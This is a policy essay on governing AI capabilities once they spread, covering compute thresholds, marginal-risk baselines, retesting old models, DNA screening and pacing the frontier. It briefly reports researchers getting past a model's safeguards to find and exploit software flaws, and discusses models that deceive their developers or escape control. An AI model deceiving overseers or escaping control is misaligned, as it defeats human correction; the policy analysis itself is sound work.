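Suppose a model needs a score of 60 to guide a novice through an attack on a company network. In this invented example, one country regulates every model within 20 points of the best, and another regulates every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The best score rises 15 points a year, while the computation needed to reach 60 falls by a factor of six each year.

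| Year | Best model's score | Line 20 points below it | Operations needed to train a model that scores 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 85 | 65 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 5.6 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 115 | 95 | 9.3 × 10^23 |

In year 0, both rules cover a new model that scores 60. A year later, neither rule covers a new model with that score, and by year 2 such a model would also fall below the EU's lower threshold. The second country still covers the original model from year 0, because the computation used to train it never changes, but the first country no longer does.

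The fixed line also covers many models that nobody meant to include. In February 2025 xAI's Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will be above that line by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Most of their developers would have to write risk plans and reports for models well behind the leaders, while a small, efficient model with a dangerous skill could stay below the line.

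Maldonado proposes that CAISI, the US government's testing body, define the category by capabilities relevant to the risks and update the definition regularly, so that the category stays small. This would remove the arbitrary number. But a category based on dangerous capabilities stays small only while few models have them. Once fifty models can guide a novice through an attack, the regulator has to cover all fifty or raise the threshold above a level that is still dangerous.

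### What training compute leaves out

Training compute was a reasonable starting point for regulation. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that the laws assumed developers would improve their models mainly through ever larger pretraining runs. Only a few rich companies could afford these runs, the chips and electricity were hard to hide, and researchers could roughly predict how good a model would be from the resources used to train it. Regulators could therefore prepare for new models and leave everyone else alone.

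Caputo thought this period might be ending. The leading companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large training runs, and some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. He used the term "pretraining frontier" for the most that developers could achieve by scaling up pretraining alone. If they hit that limit and turned to other methods, such as having models reason at length, he expected many more companies to produce leading models. Regulators could then no longer rely on knowing who the important developers were.

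His doubts about pretraining now look premature, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in the years before. But his legal argument only requires that other methods add a lot of capability, as reasoning training did for o1.

The thresholds are a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, as a few models with roughly known training compute show. Epoch AI estimated the figures for R1 and o1, and its figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

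| Model | Operations used in training | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | About 10^20 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10^24 | No | No |
| OpenAI's o1 | Perhaps 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 3 | More than 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

R1 did more than any other model of its time to make strong reasoning publicly available, yet it falls below both compute thresholds. Anthropic is one of the companies California's law was written for, but according to Sam McCandlish, most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Unless he left out computation that the law includes, those models don't count as frontier models in California.

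It is hard to decide which computation to count toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list some of the difficulties in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count the computation used to write it. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so some of the work happens twice. If models one day keep learning while people use them, training would never end and the total would keep growing. States could settle these questions differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

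The main problem with using this measure for old models is that important changes can require very little training compute. The fine-tuning that taught Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to reason took about seven chip-hours, or roughly 10^19 operations, which is a millionth of the EU's threshold. Scaffolds and repeated attempts can make a model more capable without adding any training compute. Caputo also points out that the EU's definition refers to "models", while much of the risk may come from systems and agents that people build around them.

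### Comparing each release with the last

A regulator could ask how much danger a new model adds instead of how much compute it used. Most developers already try to assess this marginal risk, and they have good reason to prefer it to total risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody can calculate the total risk with much confidence, but it is often possible to compare what people can do with and without a particular model.

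How much risk a model adds depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether a company should count its own or only its competitors'. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) calls the two main choices "pre-AI" and "post-AI". A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models that people can already get.

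A post-AI baseline compares a new model with the high-water mark. As the mark rises, the same model seems to add less, and eventually nothing.

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 1% without AI. Developers approve any release that raises it by less than half a percentage point, and each new model raises it by d = 0.4 points. After n releases the risk is

r_n = r_0 + nd.

If developers instead think in percentages, and each release raises the current risk by a fraction g, then

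r_n = r_0 (1 + g)^n.

With g = 20%, the steps are smaller at first, but they soon become much larger:

| Releases so far | Risk if each adds 0.4 points | Risk if each adds 20% of the current level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 9.0% | 38.3% |

Every release in the table passed its developer's test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth for this reason, and calls judging each open-weight release against the one before a "slippery slope". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks. This recommendation would rule out the table's last column but not its middle one.

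Suppose developers compare every model with the original 1% and refuse to go more than two points above it. The first series then stops after five releases, at 3%. But refusing the sixth model doesn't bring the risk back down, and if a rival publishes an equivalent model, the careful developer loses customers without preventing the increase. The argument for a post-AI baseline is that it measures what a particular decision will change. A pre-AI baseline better shows how far the total risk has risen, and a government would want to know both figures.

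The 2025 paper found that developers were inconsistent in saying which baseline they used. It recommends that they state it clearly and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's policy uses both kinds of baseline. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI judges whether a model gives novices dangerous help with biology by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Newer models don't change this pre-AI baseline, so an old model that exceeds it still does after they are released. But the same policy lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

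OpenAI isn't unusual in this. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined thirteen published safety frameworks, companies' policies for testing and limiting severe risks. At least six refer in some way to the risk from a company's models relative to its competitors'. The first version of Anthropic's framework, in 2023, allowed for this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it was enough that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

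Meta's framework counts a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model is essential, so neither would count. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

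With a post-AI baseline, a developer compares its model with the most dangerous one available, so the standard loosens as more dangerous models appear. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art.

Even if a rival's model is just as dangerous, weaker safeguards can still lead to harm. An attacker may not know about the rival's model, or may find it hard to run, especially if it is an open-weight model and the attacker has only used chatbots. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make the comparison accurately, since companies struggle to measure the capabilities of their own models.

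The comparison works better for protecting weights from theft. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let developers consider open models when deciding how much security they need. It is less clear whether the code allows the same for safeguards against misuse.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, still lists inconsistent and shifting baselines as an unsolved problem, because they could let total risk rise undetected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". A dangerous tool could meet that condition when it is new and no longer meet it a year later, only because it has become common.

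### Testing a model again after release

Safety frameworks could make up for some of this if developers kept testing their old models as techniques improved. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared in December 2025, nine specified when or how often the company would test its models, typically during training, before release and afterwards. Seven included a plan to try to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing.

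NVIDIA's framework did neither, although the company's own conversion of Llama 3.1 405B had shown how much a released model can gain. Meta's framework did both, but NVIDIA converted the model after Meta had published the weights, so a new test by Meta could only have warned people.

Anthropic's framework at the time, version 2.2, was meant to allow for later improvements. It called for a new comprehensive assessment of a model, new or existing, once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The rule is sensible for a closed model, which the company can still fix or withdraw. But six months is a guess at how fast techniques improve, and a single good scaffold could appear the week after a test.

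*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also points out that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even if the model hasn't changed. The paper scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, so a company that does more than it promises would look worse than it is.

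Many commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company has kept its word. This now matters legally, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. A violation is much harder to show if the developer promised to retest old models "as appropriate" rather than every six months.

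Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. In the first version, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published the same day, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky acknowledged that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He added that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Version 3.1, from April, made only what Anthropic describes as minor changes.

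A policy that allows for competitors' behaviour is weakest where old models matter most. The companies behind the strongest open-weight models of 2026, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, were not among the twelve that METR listed. If their models reach a dangerous level without safeguards, every other company with such a policy has a reason to relax its own safeguards.

### The directive of June 2026

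In June 2026 the US government tried restricting a leading model outright. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

An export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off access to two models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models online. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

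The reason was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year.

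Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department had first reviewed the national security concerns. Fable 5 came back the next day, after nearly nineteen days offline.

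If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did nothing to stop an attacker from finding those particular flaws, because the attacker could have used an older or weaker model throughout. Meanwhile, some partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair software lost access to it for two weeks. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an incentive to play down the bypass. Other models' success with the flaws in Amazon's report doesn't rule out that the technique could have brought out something more serious. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no hacking abilities unique to Mythos, and that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

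The episode also shows how much control a government has over a closed model. The government acted three days after the release, and the models were offline almost immediately. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have come too late to withdraw them.

How long such control is useful depends on the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests, so a permanent ban on Mythos 5 would have kept that level of ability out of general reach for only about five months. The ban might have delayed this a little longer if the US government is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, because a longer ban would have denied Moonshot some of those outputs. After that, the ban would mainly have kept Mythos 5 from people who obey export controls.

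Anthropic responded by working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a shared scale for the severity of such bypasses. One of the scale's four criteria is how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The Amazon technique would have scored low on this criterion, which seems right for deciding how urgently to respond. But the criterion is another post-AI baseline. A bypass that lets people build working attacks would score high today and low in a year if an open-weight model can build them by then, even though the attacks would do the same damage.

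Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported in July that federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for measuring what frontier models can do. The leading laboratories were objecting that the existing process was largely improvised. A fixed set of tests could in principle show when any model crosses a given level of capability, but only if agencies also run it on models no longer at the frontier.

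### Why governments still need frontier rules

Frontier rules are practical because they cover so few firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems. Governments have few experts who understand these models, so it makes sense to send them where a new danger will probably appear first. A rule that covered everyone with a copy of an old model would need thousands of inspectors and would mostly bother people doing nothing wrong.

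They also see frontier regulation largely as a way to gather evidence. The public currently depends on a handful of companies to find out what the newest models can do. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would give those companies a reason not to look for such abilities. A law that applies regardless of what they find avoids this problem.

Loss of control is the strongest case for regulating how models are developed. Rules about use come too late if a model learns during training to deceive its developer, because the people who use it later can hardly be expected to notice. The marginal-risk argument is also weakest here. If one company's model has a 1% chance of escaping control, a second company can't excuse its own 1% by pointing to the first, because together they raise the chance that at least one model escapes to almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add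 that escaped systems might make each other worse.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep the focus on the frontier but regulate companies instead of models. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They expect this threshold to need updating less often than one based on models, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models. The spending threshold would also be easier for legislators to follow.

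Some risks have little to do with any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire a saboteur. It might also have a very capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model with that knowledge, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. A rule that only required examining each model separately would miss the danger of combining them.

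The company-based approach has a clear advantage for old models because it can cover everything a large developer runs. That includes old models kept online for existing customers and small ones such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below the proposed compute thresholds. A regulator could require the company to put its newest filters on all of them. A rule that follows the leading models would stop covering the oldest ones first.

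Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would still miss many of the developers that raise the high-water mark. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much as Anthropic on computing in 2025, so a spending trigger set high enough to exempt smaller firms might exempt them too. Both are also in China, where an American law has limited force. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim their approach should be the only one, and their proposal is explicitly about risks from the most advanced systems.

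They think AI companies should be regulated more like banks than like drug makers, because a bank can make its products risky overnight by changing how it operates, while a drug maker usually can't make a drug riskier after it has shipped. This approach stops working for open-weight models. Like a drug, an open-weight model leaves its developer's hands, but it can still become riskier because other people go on improving it. Inspecting the developer, however thoroughly, doesn't cover what those people do.

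## Policies for capabilities that have already spread

Governments can do little about copies of a model that people already have. They can still try to delay the next dangerous model, restrict the hardware needed to run it, or prepare for what people will do with it. Most of the argument about AI misuse is over how much effort each deserves.

### Holding capability back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a three-part plan for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. Toner opposes this plan.

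The first part, compute security, means knowing where every advanced AI chip is. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and owners would have to report any resale or move. Officials would inspect data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to confirm that the chips were still there. Manufacturers could also update the chips' built-in software so that a chip shuts itself down if it is in the wrong country. A chip can estimate its location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres.

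Information security protects model weights and research ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be strong enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees. They don't aim to stop the best foreign intelligence services, because that could take years and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies. They think publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival power, because terrorists would get them too. They suggest an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

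The last part, AI security, covers safeguards on closed services. A company could check customers' identities, for example, and let a verified virologist ask questions that it blocks for anonymous users. Developers would also be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause mass harm.

Of these measures, only compute security can affect a model that people have already downloaded, but tracking advanced chips would not stop anyone from running a 32-billion-parameter model on a gaming graphics card.

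Toner objects that such controls cost more and more over time. In an invented example, a dangerous capability at first requires 10,000 advanced chips, and the requirement falls fourfold each year. It would take about 156 chips after three years and about ten after five. Inspectors who began with a few dozen data centres would end up visiting university departments and small firms. Toner writes that within a couple of years, something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop.

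Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use", and that it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment, though Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely. She supports limited delays, and values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months before open equivalents appear. Both sides therefore want time to prepare, but they disagree about how extensive the controls should be for a delay of months.

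Toner also suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation are at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. She suspects they also expect progress to be so fast that controls would be needed only briefly. She thinks talking about terrorists backfires, because listeners hear a proposal for permanent surveillance.

### How long an adaptation buffer lasts

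An adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a particular dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it. It ends when the capability is widely available. If the warning comes w months before the first model reaches the capability, and open-weight models follow L months after that model, the buffer is

B = w + L.

With three months' warning and a six-month lag, defenders have nine months. If their defence takes two years to install, they will finish 15 months too late even if they start immediately.

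Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Delaying wide availability increases L, while better forecasting increases w. For forecasting, she supports uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Defenders can also shorten the installation time, for example by settling contracts and legal questions before they need the defence. The table applies each of these to the example:

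| Case | Warning | Lag | Buffer | Time to install | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 24 months | 15 months |
| Open release comes six months later | 3 months | 12 months | 15 months | 24 months | 9 months |
| Warning comes a year earlier | 15 months | 6 months | 21 months | 24 months | 3 months |
| Preparation halves the installation time | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months | 3 months |

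The buffer can also be zero. If somebody finds a technique that brings out a dangerous ability in a model that is already public, the ability becomes widely available at the same time as defenders learn about it. Defenders then have only the protections they installed earlier for other reasons.

A short delay can still be worth a lot when a defence protects people as it is installed. Suppose hospitals install a defence at a steady rate over D = 24 months, starting when the nine-month buffer begins. When the capability becomes widely available, 37.5% of them have the defence. The rest get it over the following 15 months, so the average hospital is exposed for

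(D − B)² / 2D = 4.7 months.

With no buffer, the average would be 12 months. Delaying open release by another three months reduces the average from 4.7 months to 3.0. Each extra month helps less than the one before, because fewer hospitals are still waiting.

The average is misleading if attackers can pick the weakest target and do as much harm there as anywhere else. For example, someone who wants dangerous DNA needs only one company that will sell it. In such cases a partly installed defence may achieve very little, and the 15 months in the table are a better measure than the average.

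### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Adaptation is therefore the kind of policy still available once a high-water mark has risen. The paper describes a chain of five steps, in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used, causing an initial harm and then wider damage. Adaptation acts on the last three steps, whereas most AI policy acts on the first two.

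Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fake emails to a company's staff. The company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, which they call avoidance. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by letting very few people open sensitive files. It can also keep some false documents on its servers, so that whoever buys the stolen files can't trust them. This is a remedy, because it reduces the damage after the theft.

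The same division works for the two kinds of attack that people worry about most. The examples below come mainly from Bernardi and colleagues and from Toner:

| Type of measure | Attacks on critical infrastructure | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to trace and prosecute attackers across borders | Screening of DNA orders and of the people who place them |
| Defence | Faster repair of software flaws, shared warnings | Stockpiled masks, early detection of outbreaks |
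| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid | Factories that can quickly make more vaccines and treatments |

Avoidance can also mean making attackers expect to be caught. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, treats the ability to identify an attacker as a deterrent. This would deter a government more than it would deter a terrorist who expects to die.

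Many of these measures work regardless of which model the attacker used. A backup generator keeps a hospital running whether the attack on the grid came from a new model or from an old one with a better scaffold. A company that screens DNA orders doesn't need to know which chatbot designed the sequence. Such defences don't become obsolete every time the high-water mark rises, although a much more capable model might help an attacker get around them. In biology, this is a reason to guard the step where a digital design becomes a physical molecule, since every attacker who starts with a design has to go through it.

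Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. Countries can fail to carry out a response even when they understand the risk well. For example, governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known.

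### What governments and companies had done by December 2026

The clearest progress is in DNA screening. On 5 November 2026, the United States published a national policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences, which they previously did voluntarily. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports reactions from several biosecurity researchers, including Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the change real progress, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who said it would make DNA harder to misuse.

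They also found large gaps. The policy requires screening only for sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so Esvelt expects that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. The policy also doesn't cover researchers without federal funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that it applies only in the United States and only to new machines, though laboratories already own many old ones. It encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require them to. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to do much of the work without enough funding.

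Old DNA machines pose much the same problem as old AI models, because rules for new products don't apply to the ones people already have. A government could at least collect the machines, though.

The policy also shows that an apparently simple defence can take years to put in place. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included DNA screening rules, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for screening again in 2025. The new policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not fully apply until October 2027, four years after Biden's order. By Toner's account, the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by 2025.

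NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the rules to all other buyers with a law that has already been drafted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

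*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. There should also be enough secrecy that an attacker can't tell which suppliers might let an order through. Secrecy matters because an attacker who knows which suppliers don't screen will succeed almost every time. If 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, an order placed with a random supplier gets through 28% of the time.

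In software, the main efforts so far are the repair programmes and faster updates that followed Mythos, which have mostly helped organisations that already had security staff. According to Goemans and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has started a societal resilience programme that studies how people use AI and what could go wrong. None of this amounts to the large capacity-building effort for infrastructure operators that Toner had in mind.

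### Measuring the high-water mark

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already test some prominent open-weight models after release. To track the high-water mark, they would have to test such models regularly and retest old ones whenever a promising technique appears.

Goemans and colleagues think it is becoming too hard to find the most a model could ever do, so developers should ask what a given actor, with given resources, could get out of it in a given time. An agency could ask the same question about all public models together. For each dangerous ability, it might estimate the best result that a hobbyist could get with $1,000, a criminal gang with $100,000 and a government with $10 million. It would update an estimate when a better model, a new scaffold or lower prices changed what these actors could do.

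Goemans and colleagues propose that developers look for new techniques on software sites, in research papers, on social media and on leaderboards for AI agents. The retests could be fairly cheap. In the British hacking tests, one attempt at a simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. At that price, testing 20 old models with five new scaffolds, ten times each, would take 1,000 attempts and cost about $46,000. Skilled staff and fine-tuning would cost much more, so the agency would have to concentrate on the models closest to a dangerous level.

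An agency that retests a released model can't recall it, so it would need to decide beforehand how to respond to a bad result. It could warn hosting companies, shorten the deadline for government departments to install updates, or ask DNA suppliers to check certain orders more carefully. It would also have to be careful about what it published, because attackers could use a report that a particular old model becomes dangerous with a particular scaffold. Security researchers have a similar problem with software flaws, and usually tell the software's maintainers before publishing.

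Before publishing new weights, a developer could leave a margin for later gains. If C is the model's score in the best available test, g is the improvement expected from future techniques and R is the level an attack requires, the developer would publish only if

C + g < R.

Suppose a model scores 48, an attack requires 60, and earlier models gained up to 15 points in the two years after release. The model might then reach 63, so the developer should not publish the weights but could still offer the model as a closed service.

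Estimating g is difficult. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for gains from extra computation, which tend to follow regular curves. In AISI's illustration of a hacking model, each doubling of the token budget added about 5.4 percentage points to the success rate. If running the model became eight times cheaper, the same money would buy three more doublings, adding about 16 points. Gains from better scaffolds are less predictable. Goemans and colleagues admit that developers can't yet base important safety decisions on such forecasts.

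A margin would also hold back models that have not done anything dangerous in a test, and companies would probably resist that. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies, including NVIDIA and Amazon, tried to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. They argued that closed models aren't inherently safe either, since people can break into them or misuse them.

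In a statement Anthropic published the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a general ban on open-weight models and called harmless ones a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. To work, the tests would have to be worldwide and include China. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because such weapons would threaten it too. Without China, a testing rule would not have covered GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro before their release.

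### Regulating systems and cloud services

If scaffolds and computation can make an old model dangerous, governments could regulate the companies that provide them. Goemans and colleagues call regulating scaffold providers "system governance". They would exempt most products built on AI models, such as language-learning apps, because these don't extend what the models can do. But a company whose programming agent is much more capable than the model inside it might have to test the agent for dangerous abilities and add its own safeguards. Product liability laws already make some such companies responsible for harm.

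Goemans and colleagues concede that it would be hard to pick the relevant companies out of a huge number. A more basic problem for old models is that a dangerous scaffold may not come from a company. ARTEX, for example, was free software, and its copies kept spreading after it disappeared from GitHub.

Cloud governance would instead involve the companies that rent out computers. They could verify customers' identities, scan some of their work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation. For example, an attacker searching a large body of code for flaws might use an unusually large amount of computing power.

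Each signal alone would produce far too many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, of whom 20 are attackers, and a detector flags 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. It flags 18 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers. If the company investigates only customers whom a second, independent detector with the same accuracy also flags, about 16 attackers and 100 innocent customers remain. Goemans and colleagues also think cloud monitoring looks most promising when companies combine signals. But real signals may not be independent. A legitimate security firm examines dangerous code and uses a lot of computing power, so both detectors might flag it, and the cloud company would have to know who its customer is to tell the firm from an attacker.

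Identity checks and monitoring by cloud companies face serious obstacles. Critics consider identity checks incompatible with privacy rules. Customers who rent bare hardware often expect that nobody can see their work, and inspecting it while keeping it private might require advances in encrypted computing. Cloud companies would have to coordinate, since an attacker could otherwise move to a less careful one. Nobody yet knows whether large-scale monitoring would be legal or commercially viable, or whether attackers will use enough computation to stand out.

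An attacker who owns a suitable machine doesn't need a cloud company, so cloud governance mainly helps with the largest open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues don't think all their proposals are ready to use, but they argue that governments should study them before the current approach visibly fails.

### What a slower frontier would do

A pause in developing new models would not lower the high-water mark. Open-weight models would keep catching up until they matched the most capable models built before the pause. But slower progress at the frontier could still make people safer, because defenders would have less to catch up with.

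Suppose the best closed model gains r points a month and open-weight models follow L months behind. Defenders need d months to deal with everything a new leading model can do. If d is longer than L, attackers are ahead of the defences by

r(d − L) points.

With r = 2, L = 6 and d = 12, the difference is 12 points. If the leaders progress half as fast and nothing else changes, the difference falls to six points. If they stop completely, open-weight models catch up with them after six months, and defences catch up with both after twelve. Attackers would then have no advantage except from new techniques.

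But followers may not slow down when the leaders do. In the example, open-weight models start 12 points behind. If the leaders slow to one point a month and the followers continue at two, the followers catch up after a year. From then on, the followers determine how fast the frontier advances, and defenders no longer have better models to prepare with. The followers would catch up more slowly if they depend on distilling the leaders' newest models. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, partly to keep the American lead.

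Techniques for using existing models would also keep improving during a pause. A moratorium on new data centres would limit the computation available for training and, to some extent, for running models. But it would hardly affect the scaffolds, written instructions and checking tools that people build around existing models, as some supporters of moratoriums accept. A scaffold may be a few hundred lines of code, so satellites can't detect it. Developers need computation to test scaffolds, but far less than to train a leading model.

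These gains may be limited to a two- or threefold improvement in what a model can usefully do, with the easiest gains coming first. Teams of cooperating agents may not work well until the underlying models improve. The hacking tests also suggest that more computation could not have brought GPT-4o close to the models of 2026. A long pause would therefore probably slow the rise of the high-water mark a good deal once open-weight models had caught up, but would not stop it.

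In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that the models of 2023 were too weak for a slowdown to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk, because these models can deceive people and attack computers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but outlined a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and limits on the pace of development. Under this law, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

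He also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the company has promised only not to use the new model for AI capabilities research during those days. This might delay the next model, but it doesn't lengthen the lag for the new one, because customers can still use it and rivals can still learn from its answers.

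Häggström compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, and says that Anthropic offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when it should stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive but also wants much more. His forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. It estimates that the 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

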